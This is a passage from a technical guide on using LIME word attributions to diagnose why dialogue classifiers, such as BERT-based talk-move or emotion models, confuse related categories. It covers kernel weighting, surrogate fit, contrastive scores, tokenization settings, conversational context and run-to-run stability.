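Based on these numbers, "Great" caused the error. It raises the probability of affirmation and lowers that of question, while "why" does the reverse and "five" has little effect. The table shows that without "Great" the classifier would have been right, with a probability of 0.80 for question.

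The weights are in units of probability, so each one estimates how much the probability would change if the word were removed. In the package's example from the newsgroup data, the classifier gave one message a 0.57 probability of atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards it. Removing both should leave 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual probability was close to that. The estimate is less accurate for the student's utterance. "Great" has a weight of −0.325, so removing it should raise the probability of question from 0.30 to about 0.63, but the actual probability was 0.80.

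### What changes under LIME's own settings

LIME gives the eight masks unequal weight. For a three-word utterance, it removes one, two or three words with equal probability, and the resulting texts have kernel weights of 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003, respectively. About a third of the perturbed texts contain only punctuation and have almost no influence. The original utterance appears only once among the 5,000 texts, so it accounts for less than a thousandth of the total weight. The six masks that remove one or two words account for nearly all the weight, and the three that remove one word account for about 76%.

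The word weights under the two schemes are:

| Word | Affirmation, equal masks | Affirmation, LIME's defaults | Question, equal masks | Question, LIME's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | +0.575 | +0.56 | −0.325 | −0.36 |
| why | −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.37 |
| five | −0.025 | −0.01 | +0.025 | +0.09 |

LIME would approach the default values with a very large number of samples. An actual run would differ slightly because the samples are random.

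Most of the weights barely change, but the weight of "five" for question more than triples. Adding "five" never raises the probability of question by more than 0.05, whatever other words are present, yet its weight is 0.09. The excess arises because "Great" and "why" together produce a lower question score than their separate effects would suggest. Among the three texts that lack one word, only the one without "five" contains both "Great" and "why". The surrogate has no term for this combination, so part of the low score is assigned to the absence of "five", which raises that word's weight. With equal masks, the combination occurs just as often with "five" as without it, so the distortion disappears.

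LIME's word weights therefore depend on the sampling scheme and kernel, and these differ between libraries. By default, the Interpreto library perturbs each word with a probability of 0.5. For a three-word utterance, that would make all eight masks equally likely, although Interpreto's kernel still weights them by distance. It also uses only 100 perturbed texts and explains logits instead of probabilities. Two people who report "LIME weights" for the same utterance may have computed different quantities.

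SHAP, a widely used alternative to LIME, differs from it in a similar way. It is based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to an empty text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that one version, KernelSHAP, obtains these values from the same kind of regression as LIME, but with a special kernel and no penalty. LIME's kernel does not produce Shapley values. In the example, the Shapley values for question are −0.325, +0.40 and +0.025, the same as when all masks are weighted equally. They match because no effect in the table depends on all three words at once, but in general they would differ.

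Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score of the full text and the score of the text with no words. LIME's weights are guaranteed to do so only if the surrogate fits perfectly, a limitation that *GRALIS* (2026), a mathematical comparison of attribution methods, also notes. In the example, the weights for question add up to the right difference, 0.10, even though the fit is imperfect. With other scores they might not add up, so a LIME weight is not a share of the prediction.

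### How well the surrogate fits

LIME reports how closely the surrogate follows the classifier as an R-squared value:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for text $i$, and $\bar y$ is the weighted mean of the classifier's scores. The best possible value is 1, according to the documentation of scikit-learn's `sklearn.linear_model.Ridge`, the regression routine that LIME uses. A value of 0 means the surrogate predicts no better than $\bar y$.

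With equally weighted masks, the squared errors for question add up to 0.0625 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.595, so R-squared is about 0.89, compared with 0.99 for affirmation. The surrogate for question is less accurate because the effect of "Great" depends on "why". Adding "Great" lowers the probability of question by 0.50 when "why" is present and by 0.15 when it is not. The weight of −0.325 is the average of these two effects and matches neither. The surrogate also predicts an impossible probability of −0.05 for "Great" alone, because a linear model's predictions are not limited to between 0 and 1.

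A poor fit means that no set of separate word weights describes the classifier's behaviour on these texts well. Suppose a classifier outputs "hint" when an utterance contains both "try" and "again" or neither of them, but not when it contains only one. If each combination of the two words counts equally in the fit, both word weights and R-squared are zero, although the prediction depends entirely on those two words. Someone who saw only the weights would conclude that neither word mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that a classifier that is highly non-linear even near the utterance may have no faithful linear explanation. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) stresses that users need to know how closely the surrogate mimics the classifier, because the weights describe the surrogate.

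A low R-squared can also have simpler causes. LIME may have left out words that matter because the user asked for a short list. Or the score may barely vary across the perturbed texts, so that even small differences the surrogate misses make up a large share of the total variation. Asking for more words tests the first possibility, and checking the range of scores tests the second.

Narrowing the kernel can improve a poor fit up to a point for classifiers with smooth numerical inputs, since a curve looks straighter over a shorter stretch. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) gives an informal result that a linear surrogate's error is at least proportional to the classifier's curvature times the square of the neighbourhood's radius. The error shrinks with the radius but never reaches zero. With text, the radius cannot shrink in this way, because the smallest possible change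 is the removal of a whole word. An extremely narrow kernel would leave only the texts that lack a single word, and these cannot show how words act in combination.

A high R-squared can overstate how well the surrogate matches the classifier. Under LIME's default settings, which also inflate the weight of "five", R-squared for question rises from 0.89 to about 0.94, mainly because the texts that the surrogate gets most wrong have little weight. R-squared also measures accuracy across all the perturbed texts, while the user wants to know about one utterance. In the example, the default surrogates predict probabilities of about 0.65 for affirmation and 0.40 for question on the original text, which add up to more than 1. The classifier's actual probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30. The package returns the surrogate's prediction along with R-squared, so comparing it with the classifier's probability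 takes no extra queries.

### What the weights converge to

LIME's weights depend on random draws, but Mardaoui and Garreau proved that they approach fixed values as the number of perturbed texts grows, provided the classifier's scores are bounded, as probabilities are. These values depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. The analysis does not cover LIME's word selection step.

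The theorem is little help in deciding how many perturbed texts to use. The number it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default width, the exponential factor alone is more than $10^{69}$. The researchers acknowledge that the requirement is unreasonable for long texts and narrow kernels. In their experiments, 5,000 perturbed texts were enough for LIME's weights to match the theory closely.

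They also derived an exact formula for the limiting values. It is long, but it simplifies when the kernel is very wide and the text has many words:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid \text{word } j \text{ kept}\big]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid \text{word } k \text{ kept}\big]\right)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the classifier's score for a random perturbed text $X$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the perturbed texts that meet the condition. A word has a large positive weight if the average score for texts that keep it is well above the typical average for texts that keep some other word.

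The simplest test is a classifier that returns 1 if the text contains "sorry" and 0 otherwise. The average score is 1 when LIME keeps "sorry". When LIME keeps some other word, the average is about 2/3, because a text that still has one given word has probably lost few words and is likely to contain "sorry" too. Three times the difference gives "sorry" a weight of about 1. The full formula gives "sorry" a weight of exactly 1 and every other word a weight of 0, for any kernel width, because the surrogate can represent this classifier perfectly and the regression recovers it.

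The weights shrink when the classifier requires several words together. If it returns 1 only when two particular words are both present, the approximate formula gives each a weight of about 0.5. With three required words, each has a weight of about 0.3, even though removing any one of them from the original text would take the score from 1 to 0. Because a word can have a modest weight and still be necessary for the prediction, some methods give weights to combinations of words.

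Another result is that the limiting weights are linear in the classifier. If $f$ and $g$ are two scoring functions and $\beta^f$ and $\beta^g$ are their word weights for the same text, then

$$\beta^{f+g}=\beta^f+\beta^g$$

Multiplying a score by a constant multiplies its weights by the same constant, and adding two scores adds their weights. With a finite number of samples, this holds exactly if LIME uses the same perturbed texts and the same words for each score, because regression coefficients are linear in the scores. So if a developer averages the probabilities of five fine-tuned classifiers, the weights for the average are the average of the five sets of weights.

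Linearity also connects the weights for different categories. The categories' probabilities always add up to one, so each word's weights across all categories add up to zero. In the example with equal masks, "Great" has weights of +0.575 for affirmation and −0.325 for question, so its weights for the remaining categories must total −0.25. Linearity also means that the weights for the difference between two categories' scores equal the differences between their weights. The weights for probabilities and the weights for logits are not related in this way, because softmax is not linear.

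Mardaoui and Garreau used linearity to analyse small decision trees, including one that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". With $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ marking the presence of the three words, the score is $z_1+z_2z_3-z_1z_2z_3$. If the kernel is wide and the review long, adding the weights of the three terms gives about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for "food" and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for each of the other two words. Removing only "about" from a review that contains all three words doesn't change the score, because "food" is enough by itself. The weight of 0.2 for "about" comes from the perturbed texts that have lost "food". The researchers ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a review of 35 distinct words, and the weights agreed well with their exact formula.

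They also studied linear classifiers that use TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rarer words more importance. For these classifiers, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. LIME therefore provably highlights the right words for simple classifiers. But the approximations assume texts of at least a few dozen words, so they are at best rough guides for an utterance as short as "Great, why five?"

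### Attention models and full transformers

Convergence and linearity also hold for a fine-tuned BERT, because the proofs require only that the classifier's scores are bounded and that the same text always gets the same score. But the proofs don't show how a word's weight relates to the computations inside the network. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) has the closest result for transformers, an analysis of a classifier with a single layer of attention.

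Attention is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words. In this small model, each position $t$ in the text has an attention weight $\alpha_t$, and these weights add up to one. Each position also has a value vector $v_t$, which represents the information the word contributes. The model averages the value vectors according to the attention weights, and a final layer $W$ turns the result into a score. A real model has several such mechanisms, called heads, side by side. With one head, the LIME weight of word $j$ at position $t$ is approximately

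$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t W v_t-\alpha_t^{\text{unk}} W v_t^{\text{unk}}\right)$$

The terms marked "unk" belong to the unknown-word placeholder that this version of LIME puts in place of a removed word. In the formula, a word's weight is about one and a half times the difference between its contribution to the score and that of the placeholder in the same position. With several heads, the weight is the average over the heads. If the word and the placeholder contribute about the same, the weight is close to zero, so the researchers advise choosing the placeholder carefully.

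Many researchers have used attention weights as explanations. They are easy to extract, but they are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word raised or lowered the score. A word can also receive a lot of attention but have no effect, if the final layer maps its value vector to zero. LIME accounts for the final layer, so its weight for such a word reflects only the placeholder's contribution. In one illustration with a sentiment classifier, all the methods tested found the word "questionable" important, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as negative. Only the two ways of summarising attention ranked "popular" as the most important word.

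Gradient methods measure how the score responds to a tiny change in the vector that represents a word. Lopardo and colleagues also derived a formula for this gradient. One part reflects the change in the word's value, and the other reflects the change in how much attention the word receives. The first part has much in common with the leading term of LIME's formula, but the rest differs. LIME's weight reflects the effect of replacing the word entirely, so the two methods can give different results for the same word even when both are calculated correctly.

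The theorem assumes a long text in which no word repeats and every word is a single token. In practice, Lopardo and colleagues also found a good match on texts with repeated words, including a negative review of 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. The greater gap is between their model and BERT, because they left out skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, and the additional non-linear functions of practical transformers. They consider skip connections easy to add, but warn that approximation errors could build up over many layers.

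No one appears to have extended the formula to a full transformer since then. For the twelve-layer classifiers commonly used on conversation, there is no proof of how a word's LIME weight depends on the network's attention weights and other parameters, so evidence that the LIME weights are faithful has to come from experiments.

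## Choosing the class score, the words and the context to explain

LIME's word weights for a misclassification depend on which class score it explains, what it counts as a word and how much of the conversation it alters. Its defaults suit a two-class document classifier, but several work poorly for classifying utterances into closely related categories.

### The predicted category, the gold category or the difference

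Unless the user names a category, LIME explains the one with index 1, the second in the list, since numbering starts at 0. This is usually the positive category when there are two, but with seven emotions it is whichever comes second. It is better to give the indices of the predicted and gold categories explicitly, after checking that the classifier and the dataset number them in the same order. Asking for the two highest-scoring categories may leave out the gold label, which can rank third or lower. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a developer sees plausible words highlighted in an emotion classifier's mistakes, and later traces the mistakes to inconsistent numbering.

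The weights for the predicted category show which words raised its score, and the weights for the gold category show which words held it down. With a confusion pair, the user wants to know why the classifier chose one category over the other. The contrast score measures this preference directly:

$$s(x) = f_{\text{pred}}(x) - f_{\text{gold}}(x)$$

Here $f_{\text{pred}}$ and $f_{\text{gold}}$ are the classifier's scores for the two categories on text $x$. The contrast score is positive when the classifier prefers the wrong category. Because LIME's weights are linear in the score, a word's contrast weight is the difference between two weights that LIME has already computed:

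$$\beta_j^{s} = \beta_j^{\text{pred}} - \beta_j^{\text{gold}}$$

The subtraction needs no further queries. For "Great, why five?" with equally weighted masks, it gives:

| Word | Affirmation (predicted) | Question (gold) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | +0.575 | −0.325 | +0.90 |
| why | −0.15 | +0.40 | −0.55 |
| five | −0.025 | +0.025 | −0.05 |

Under LIME's default sampling and kernel, the contrast weights are about +0.92, −0.52 and −0.10.

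The advantage of contrasting two categories is greatest when they are similar. Suppose "equation" has a weight of +0.30 for "hint" and +0.28 for "strategy", because tutors mention equations in both and seldom in anything else. In the list for "hint", the word looks like a leading cause of the error. But its contrast weight, the difference between the two, is only +0.02, so it had almost no effect on the choice between the categories. Battogtokh and colleagues likewise consider contrastive explanations more suitable than plain feature importance when labels are similar. They add that such explanations usually fail to show how a word relates to each label, which is why SemLa bases its own on example utterances.

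The two original weights are worth keeping, because the contrast weight alone does not show that "Great" raised the score for affirmation more than it lowered the score for question.

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) instead compute the contrast inside the network. They project the classifier's internal representation of the text so that only the features separating two categories remain. This can show which label a word is useful for, and against which alternative, but it requires access to the network's internals.

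### Choosing the alternative

Explanations of this kind compare a fact, here the predicted category, with a foil, the alternative that did not occur. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates why the foil matters with an example in which thirst explains why someone drank water instead of nothing, but not why they chose water over tea. According to the paper, choosing the foil is not trivial.

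For a classification error, the gold label is the natural class to contrast with the predicted one, but the classifier may have given it a very low probability. Suppose an emotion classifier gives anger 0.55, sadness 0.40 and disgust 0.02, and the gold label is disgust. The contrast between anger and disgust then mostly reflects what raised the probability of anger. The contrast between anger and sadness shows what put anger ahead of its closest alternative, although both answers are wrong. LIME can compute both contrasts from the same perturbed inputs, without running the classifier again.

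### Getting an exact contrast from the package

The subtraction is exact only if both categories share the same perturbed texts, so the user has to request them in one call to LIME. LIME must also keep all the words, which the user can ensure by setting `feature_selection='none'`. If LIME drops some, a word with moderate weights of opposite sign may be missing from both categories' lists even though its contrast weight is large.

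It is more convenient to add the contrast score as an extra column in the classifier's output and have LIME explain that column. The package's text explainer allows this because it does not check that the columns are probabilities. LIME then selects words for the contrast and reports its R-squared, which the user cannot calculate from the R-squared values of the two categories. In the example with equal masks, R-squared is 0.89 for question and 0.99 for the contrast, partly because the errors of the two surrogates cancel.

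### Contrastive attribution on language-model failures

The most extensive recent test of this approach on real failures used a different attribution method, AttnLRP. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied small language models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they identified the first wrong token in the output and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits. Unlike LIME, AttnLRP works inside the network, passing that difference backwards through the layers and dividing it among the input tokens.

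The weights of the input tokens alone revealed a cause in most of the cases the researchers analysed on instruction following, agent tasks and coding. A substantial share of failures on mathematics remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the weights through the layers. The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words. For example, when a user asked for an answer without commas, the word "commas" had no negative weight for writing a comma in the smallest model, but it did in a larger one. Hiding the highest-weighted tokens, about two on average, was enough to change the model's preference.

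These results cover only failures with a clear alternative, where substituting the better token led to a correct answer and the logits differed by more than 1. Between 17% and 41% of failures met these conditions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers judged by hand whether the weights revealed a cause. Finding an alternative is easier in classification because an error always comes with a gold label. The study is not evidence that LIME's contrast weights are faithful, but it suggests that it is useful to look for words that should have favoured the gold category and have a weight near zero.

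### Probabilities or logits

According to LIME's documentation, the classifier should output probabilities, while Interpreto explains logits by default because, as Poché and colleagues note, softmax makes each category's probability depend on the other categories' logits. This also affects contrasts between two categories. Suppose that removing a word from "Great, why five?" makes a third category more likely and halves the probabilities of both affirmation and question, from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.30 and 0.15. The difference in probability falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so the word appears to favour affirmation over question, even though affirmation is still twice as likely as question. The difference between the logits, $\ln(p_{\text{pred}}/p_{\text{gold}})$, stays at 0.69, correctly showing that the word has no effect on the contrast.

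Probabilities also hide the effects of words when the classifier is very confident. With two categories, a logit difference of 9 corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 and a difference of 6 to 0.9975. If removing a word lowers the difference from 9 to 6, the probability barely changes, so the word's weight would be close to zero.

In the worked example, the contrast weights for the logit difference are +2.84 for "Great", −2.01 for "why" and −0.10 for "five". On average, including "Great" multiplies the odds of affirmation versus question by $e^{2.84}$, or about 17. R-squared rises to 0.999, but the example is invented, so it isn't evidence that logits generally fit better.

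A single logit is harder to interpret because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A word may therefore raise the logit for "hint" without making "hint" more likely. The difference between two logits avoids this problem. Subtracting the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the same difference, so the logits themselves are not needed unless a probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

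A weakness of logit differences is that they treat a probability of 0.001 against 0.0001 the same way as 0.90 against 0.09, so perturbed texts on which both categories are very unlikely can influence the weights. The logit difference is still the better main score for confusion pairs, but a quick check of how the probabilities change when the leading words are removed helps to show whether the effect matters in practice.

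### What LIME counts as a word

By default, LIME splits the text at every run of characters other than letters, digits and underscores. It keeps these separators in every perturbed text, so it can't assign a weight to punctuation.

This omission is serious for conversation, where a question mark may decide whether a classifier outputs "question" and an exclamation mark may change its output from sadness to anger. Emoji and emoticons such as ":)" also remain in every text. The effect of all these characters goes into the surrogate's intercept, so the classifier may have used a question mark even if the list of weights doesn't include it.

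LIME splits contractions at the apostrophe, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t", and "can't" becomes "can" and "t". Removing "t" from "I can't" leaves "I can'", which means nearly the opposite. If an utterance contains both contractions, LIME by default treats the two "t"s as one word and removes them together. LIME is also case-sensitive, so it treats "No" and "no" in "No, no" as different words, even when explaining a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case.

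The remedy is to replace the splitting rule with a function that returns the units. The following pattern, used with Python's `re.findall`, keeps contractions whole and makes each punctuation mark a unit:

`\w+(?:['’]\w+)*|[^\w\s]`

LIME requires every unit to appear in the text exactly as written. BERT's tokenizer breaks this rule by marking the later pieces of a divided word with two hash signs, which makes LIME stop with an error. Users therefore need to be careful with wrappers such as the one in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text*, which passes the user's tokenizer to LIME as the splitting function.

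ferret, a library for explaining transformers, avoids the error by passing the numbers of the tokens to LIME in place of the text. Punctuation then receives weights, but so do fragments of words, which are hard to read. ferret also lets LIME mask the special markers around the text and sets their weights to zero afterwards. One of them is the marker at the front, whose final vector often represents the whole utterance, so some perturbed texts alter an input that no speaker controls.

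### Repeated words and the mask string

By default, LIME treats all occurrences of a word as one unit because its `bow` ("bag of words") setting is on. LIME's documentation advises turning it off only if the classifier uses word order. Transformers do, so `bow=False` is the appropriate setting for a fine-tuned BERT. It gives each position its own weight, which is useful because the second "no" in an utterance may matter even if the first does not.

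Turning the setting off also makes LIME replace hidden words with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them. This string is not in BERT's vocabulary, so the tokenizer breaks it into several meaningless pieces. A text with five hidden words contains five copies of the string and is longer than the original. The classifier may respond to these copies as well as to the missing words.

The `mask_string` setting replaces "UNKWORDZ" with another string. An empty string restores deletion, treating each word position separately. Another option is the tokenizer's mask token, which BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. SHAP uses this token by default and can merge a run of masked tokens into one. ferret uses it too. LIME ignores `mask_string` while `bow` is on, so setting only the mask string still gives deletion. The removal method that gives more trustworthy weights depends on how the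 classifier reacts to unnatural text, so the choice needs testing.

### Phrases as units

Some phrases have a function that their separate words lack. "Why don't you" often introduces a suggestion, while "why" alone is typical of a question. Removing one word at a time leaves fragments such as "don't you try again?", and the surrogate divides the phrase's joint effect among its words. A custom splitting function can return the whole phrase as one unit.

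The drawback is that the user decides in advance which words belong together, and a phrase's large weight may still come from a single word within it. It is sensible to explain single words first and use phrases when R-squared is low or the perturbed texts show that certain words act together. For long turns, the user can also choose sentences, which Interpreto's *LIME* documentation lists as an option alongside words and tokens.

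### Earlier turns of the conversation

The classifier should receive input in the same form as during training. If it was trained on isolated utterances, earlier turns cannot have influenced its prediction, and adding them would only give it unfamiliar text. If it was trained on utterances with context, omitting the context would make LIME explain a different prediction from the one that was wrong.

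The simplest way to include context is to hold it fixed. LIME receives only the utterance, and the function that calls the classifier adds the original earlier turns to each perturbed text. For the talk-move classifier of Suresh and colleagues, this means attaching the same student sentence to every altered version of the teacher's sentence. The weights then show how each of the teacher's words affected the class score in that exchange, but not how the student's words affected it, because those are the same in every text.

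Several models that Ghosal and colleagues tested process the dialogue in both directions, so the context also includes the turns after the one being classified. The models they tested first turn each utterance into a vector separately, so a developer explaining such a model can save the vectors of the unchanged turns and recompute only the vector of the altered one.

LIME can also remove words from the context, which gives every word in the conversation a weight. Eight turns of 15 words each would mean estimating up to 120 weights. The default `bow` setting also removes all copies of a word together, which is a problem when the classifier relies on repetition. If a student says "a half" and the teacher repeats "a half", the classifier may recognise restating from the repetition, but LIME would never create a text in which only one "half" remains.

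Whole turns are often better units for context than words. There are only 32 ways to keep or remove five earlier turns, so the user can test all of them and then examine the words of the turn that matters most. This is especially helpful for replies such as "okay", where LIME can only compare the word with an empty utterance. Ghosal and colleagues note that distant turns usually matter less unless a speaker refers back to them, so the nearest turns are a good place to start. Identical turns need separate units, which again requires `bow=False`.

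LIME can also damage the conversation's markup. If the text includes speaker names, LIME will remove them like any other word. If it includes the tokenizer's separator written out in brackets, the default splitter treats the letters inside as a word, and removing that word leaves empty brackets. A function that adds speaker names and separators after LIME has altered the text avoids both problems.

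### Truncated conversations

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the tokenizer is usually set to cut off the rest. The words it cuts off can't affect the prediction. If the utterance comes last and the tokenizer cuts from the end, the classifier may not receive the utterance itself.

Perturbation makes the truncation problem worse because it changes the conversation's length. When LIME deletes words near the beginning, words that were past the limit move inside it, so a deleted word's weight combines its own effect with theirs. Masking words with "UNKWORDZ" instead pushes other words past the limit. Truncating the conversation first and giving LIME only the part that the classifier received solves the problem for deletion, but a long mask string can still push words past the limit.

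### The computing cost

Explaining 200 errors with 5,000 texts per explanation takes a million classifier runs. At the speeds that Rodrigues and Vas measured, these would take about 40 minutes with RoBERTa and more than 11 days with Claude Haiku 4.5, if run one after another. Adding an equally large comparison set of correct predictions doubles the number of runs, and repeating everything with five random seeds multiplies that total by five.

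For short utterances, most of these runs are redundant. An utterance of ten distinct words has only 1,024 possible texts, but LIME sends all 5,000 to the classifier, duplicates included. If the developer stores each text's scores and reuses them, "Great, why five?" needs only eight runs. Up to twelve units give at most 4,096 combinations, so scoring them all takes fewer runs than LIME's default sample.

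### Defaults in three libraries

The defaults of LIME, Interpreto and ferret differ on nearly every point:

| Default | LIME | Interpreto | ferret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Distinct words, without punctuation | Words | The tokenizer's tokens |
| Score | Probability | Logit | Probability |
| Perturbed texts per explanation | 5,000 | 100 | Number of tokens squared, up to 5,000 |
| Texts for 200 errors of 20 tokens each | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

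Anyone who reports LIME weights should therefore name the library and list these settings. Interpreto and ferret are much faster on short utterances, but they estimate the weights from far fewer texts. For a confusion pair in conversation, the following settings are a reasonable starting point in the original package:

| Setting | Recommended choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Logit of the predicted category minus logit of the gold category | It isolates the choice between the two |
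| Word selection | Keep all words | Subtracting weights is then exact |
| Units | Whole contractions and separate punctuation marks | Question marks can receive weights, and "can't" stays intact |
| Repeated words | `bow=False` | A transformer uses word order |
| Replacement | An empty string or the tokenizer's mask token | "UNKWORDZ" adds nonsense to the text |
| Context | Same form as in training, first fixed, then removed by turns | It separates the effect of the utterance from that of the conversation |
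| Long input | Truncate before running LIME | Deletion cannot bring in words that the classifier never received |
| Number of texts | Every combination for up to 12 units, otherwise 5,000 with stored scores | It avoids paying for duplicates |

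## Checking for random variation and for effects of unnatural text

Even with well-chosen settings, LIME's word weights can be misleading. LIME samples its perturbed texts at random, so the weights vary slightly between runs. Many of those texts are also fragments that no speaker would produce, and the classifier's scores on them may have little to do with how it handles real utterances. Using more perturbed texts reduces the random variation but not the effects of unnatural text.

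### Why repeated runs differ

Scoring every combination of words removes the randomness for utterances of up to about twelve units. Longer utterances need a sample, so the weights depend on which texts LIME draws. *Green LIME* (2025), which applies the statistical design of experiments to LIME, attributes the method's instability to this random sampling. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but a different seed would still give different weights.

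The theory of weighted regression shows roughly how much noise to expect. Let $t$ be the share of words missing from a perturbed text, $\pi$ the text's kernel weight and $n$ the number of texts. Let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the surrogate's error on a text, and assume that it is similar for all texts. For an utterance with a dozen or more distinct words, the standard deviation of a word's weight over repeated runs is approximately

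$$\text{SD}(\hat\beta_j)\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\pi^2\,t(1-t)]}}{\mathbb{E}[\pi\,t(1-t)]}\approx\frac{2.9\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The figure of 2.9 applies to the default kernel width of 0.25. If the surrogate is typically wrong by 0.15, a weight's standard deviation is about 0.006 with 5,000 texts, 0.014 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 100. Quadrupling the number of texts halves the standard deviation. A weight of 0.05 is therefore easy to distinguish from zero with 5,000 texts but hard with 100.

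Longer texts need more samples, even though the number of words does not appear in the formula. The noise in each weight stays about the same, but the weights shrink as more words share the total change in the score. For a difference of 0.6, the average weight is 0.06 if ten words share it but only 0.01 if sixty do, which is not much larger than the noise with 5,000 samples. Many words then have nearly equal weights, so their order depends on chance. When LIME lists only the top ten words, which words appear also depends on chance.

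### Tests of repeatability

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) tested how LIME's explanations change with the number of perturbed texts, using fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For documents from three datasets, it compared explanations made from between 1,000 and 7,000 perturbed texts with explanations made from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 84% and 82% on two datasets and 71.5% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Similarity was lower for longer documents. On IMDB, small changes in the number of texts produced clearly different explanations below about 4,000 texts.

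These figures probably overstate how much random variation matters to someone looking for the cause of an error. The explanation made from 5,000 texts also varies randomly, so even an explanation free of random variation would not match it perfectly. Similarity between ranked lists also falls when two nearly tied words swap places, though such a swap rarely changes the diagnosis.

Computing stable weights can take a lot of processing when inputs are long. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, classified cancer pathology reports with a convolutional network, an older type of classifier. They had used LIME in earlier work on such reports, and had noted how much computing it took to get stable results on texts of that length. For the newer study they used a gradient method that needs less computing. Single utterances are far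 shorter, but a classifier that also receives many earlier turns can have inputs long enough to cause the same problem.

### Kernel width

Repeating LIME with new seeds does not show how the kernel width affects the results, because every run uses the same width. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one document against the width. The weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the sign changes not far below the default width of 0.25.

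If a word's weight changes sign with the kernel width, both signs may be correct. A narrow kernel gives most of the influence to texts that have lost few words, while a wide one gives more to short fragments. A word can lower the score in a nearly complete text and raise it in a fragment, where few other words are left to influence the classifier. For an error on a complete utterance, weights from the narrow kernel are closer to what the user wants to know, but they are noisier. At a width of 0.1, the factor of 2.9 in the formula rises to 4.7, so the same precision takes about 2.7 times as many texts.

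Checking other widths takes little computation. The width affects only how much each text counts in the fit, so a developer who has stored the texts and their scores can refit the surrogate without running the classifier again.

### A procedure for repeated runs

The following steps apply to any utterance too long for scoring every combination:

1. Run LIME with at least five seeds, which the package accepts through its `random_state` setting, and keep all words in every run.
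2. Record the mean and standard deviation of each word's contrast weight.
3. Measure how well the runs agree on the ranking of the words.
4. If the agreement is poor, double the number of perturbed texts and repeat.
5. Discard any word whose mean weight is less than two standard deviations from zero.
6. Refit the surrogate at a narrower and a wider kernel, such as 0.15 and 0.5, and set aside words whose weight changes sign.

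For the third step, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) uses a convenient measure, the mean correlation between each explanation and the average of all the others. The same calculation applied to ranks instead of weights measures rank agreement. Rank agreement is worth computing for the top few words as well as for the whole utterance, because in a long utterance, words that hardly matter can lower the overall figure by changing places. A correlation of raw weights, on the other hand, can be high simply because one word dominates every run.

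Suppose a classifier labels "Maybe try drawing the triangle first and then see which side you already know" as a hint, and the gold label is "strategy". Five runs might give these contrast weights for four of the words:

| Word | Weights in five runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| try | 0.31, 0.29, 0.33, 0.30, 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.02 | Keep |
| first | −0.14, −0.11, −0.15, −0.12, −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.02 | Keep |
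| maybe | 0.12, 0.15, 0.10, 0.14, 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Keep |
| which | 0.04, −0.01, 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Discard |

"Try" has the largest weight in every run. "First" and "maybe" sometimes swap ranks but never change sign, so the user can rely on the direction of their effects but should treat them as tied in size. "Which" has no reliable effect.

The rule of two standard deviations is strict because it tests whether a single run would reliably get the sign right, and the mean of five runs is more precise than any one of them. A discarded word may still have a small real effect that more perturbed texts would reveal. Averaging five runs of 5,000 texts gives about the same precision as one run of 25,000.

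Sampling noise also matters less for a pattern across errors than for a single case. If "try" has a positive weight in twenty errors of the same confusion pair, the noise is independent across the explanations and largely averages out. A bias from the kernel or from unnatural text can push all twenty weights in the same direction, so it may not average out.

### Stabilised variants of LIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, survey nearly fifty variants of LIME, twenty of which aim to make explanations more stable. They intervene at different points:

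| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| S-LIME | Estimates how many perturbed samples a stable explanation needs |
| BayLIME | Fits a Bayesian regression, which can include prior beliefs about the weights |
| GLIME | Draws samples from a distribution closer to the original input |
| OptiLIME | Chooses the kernel width by balancing stability against fit |
| DLIME | Groups the training data into clusters and uses the nearest real examples |

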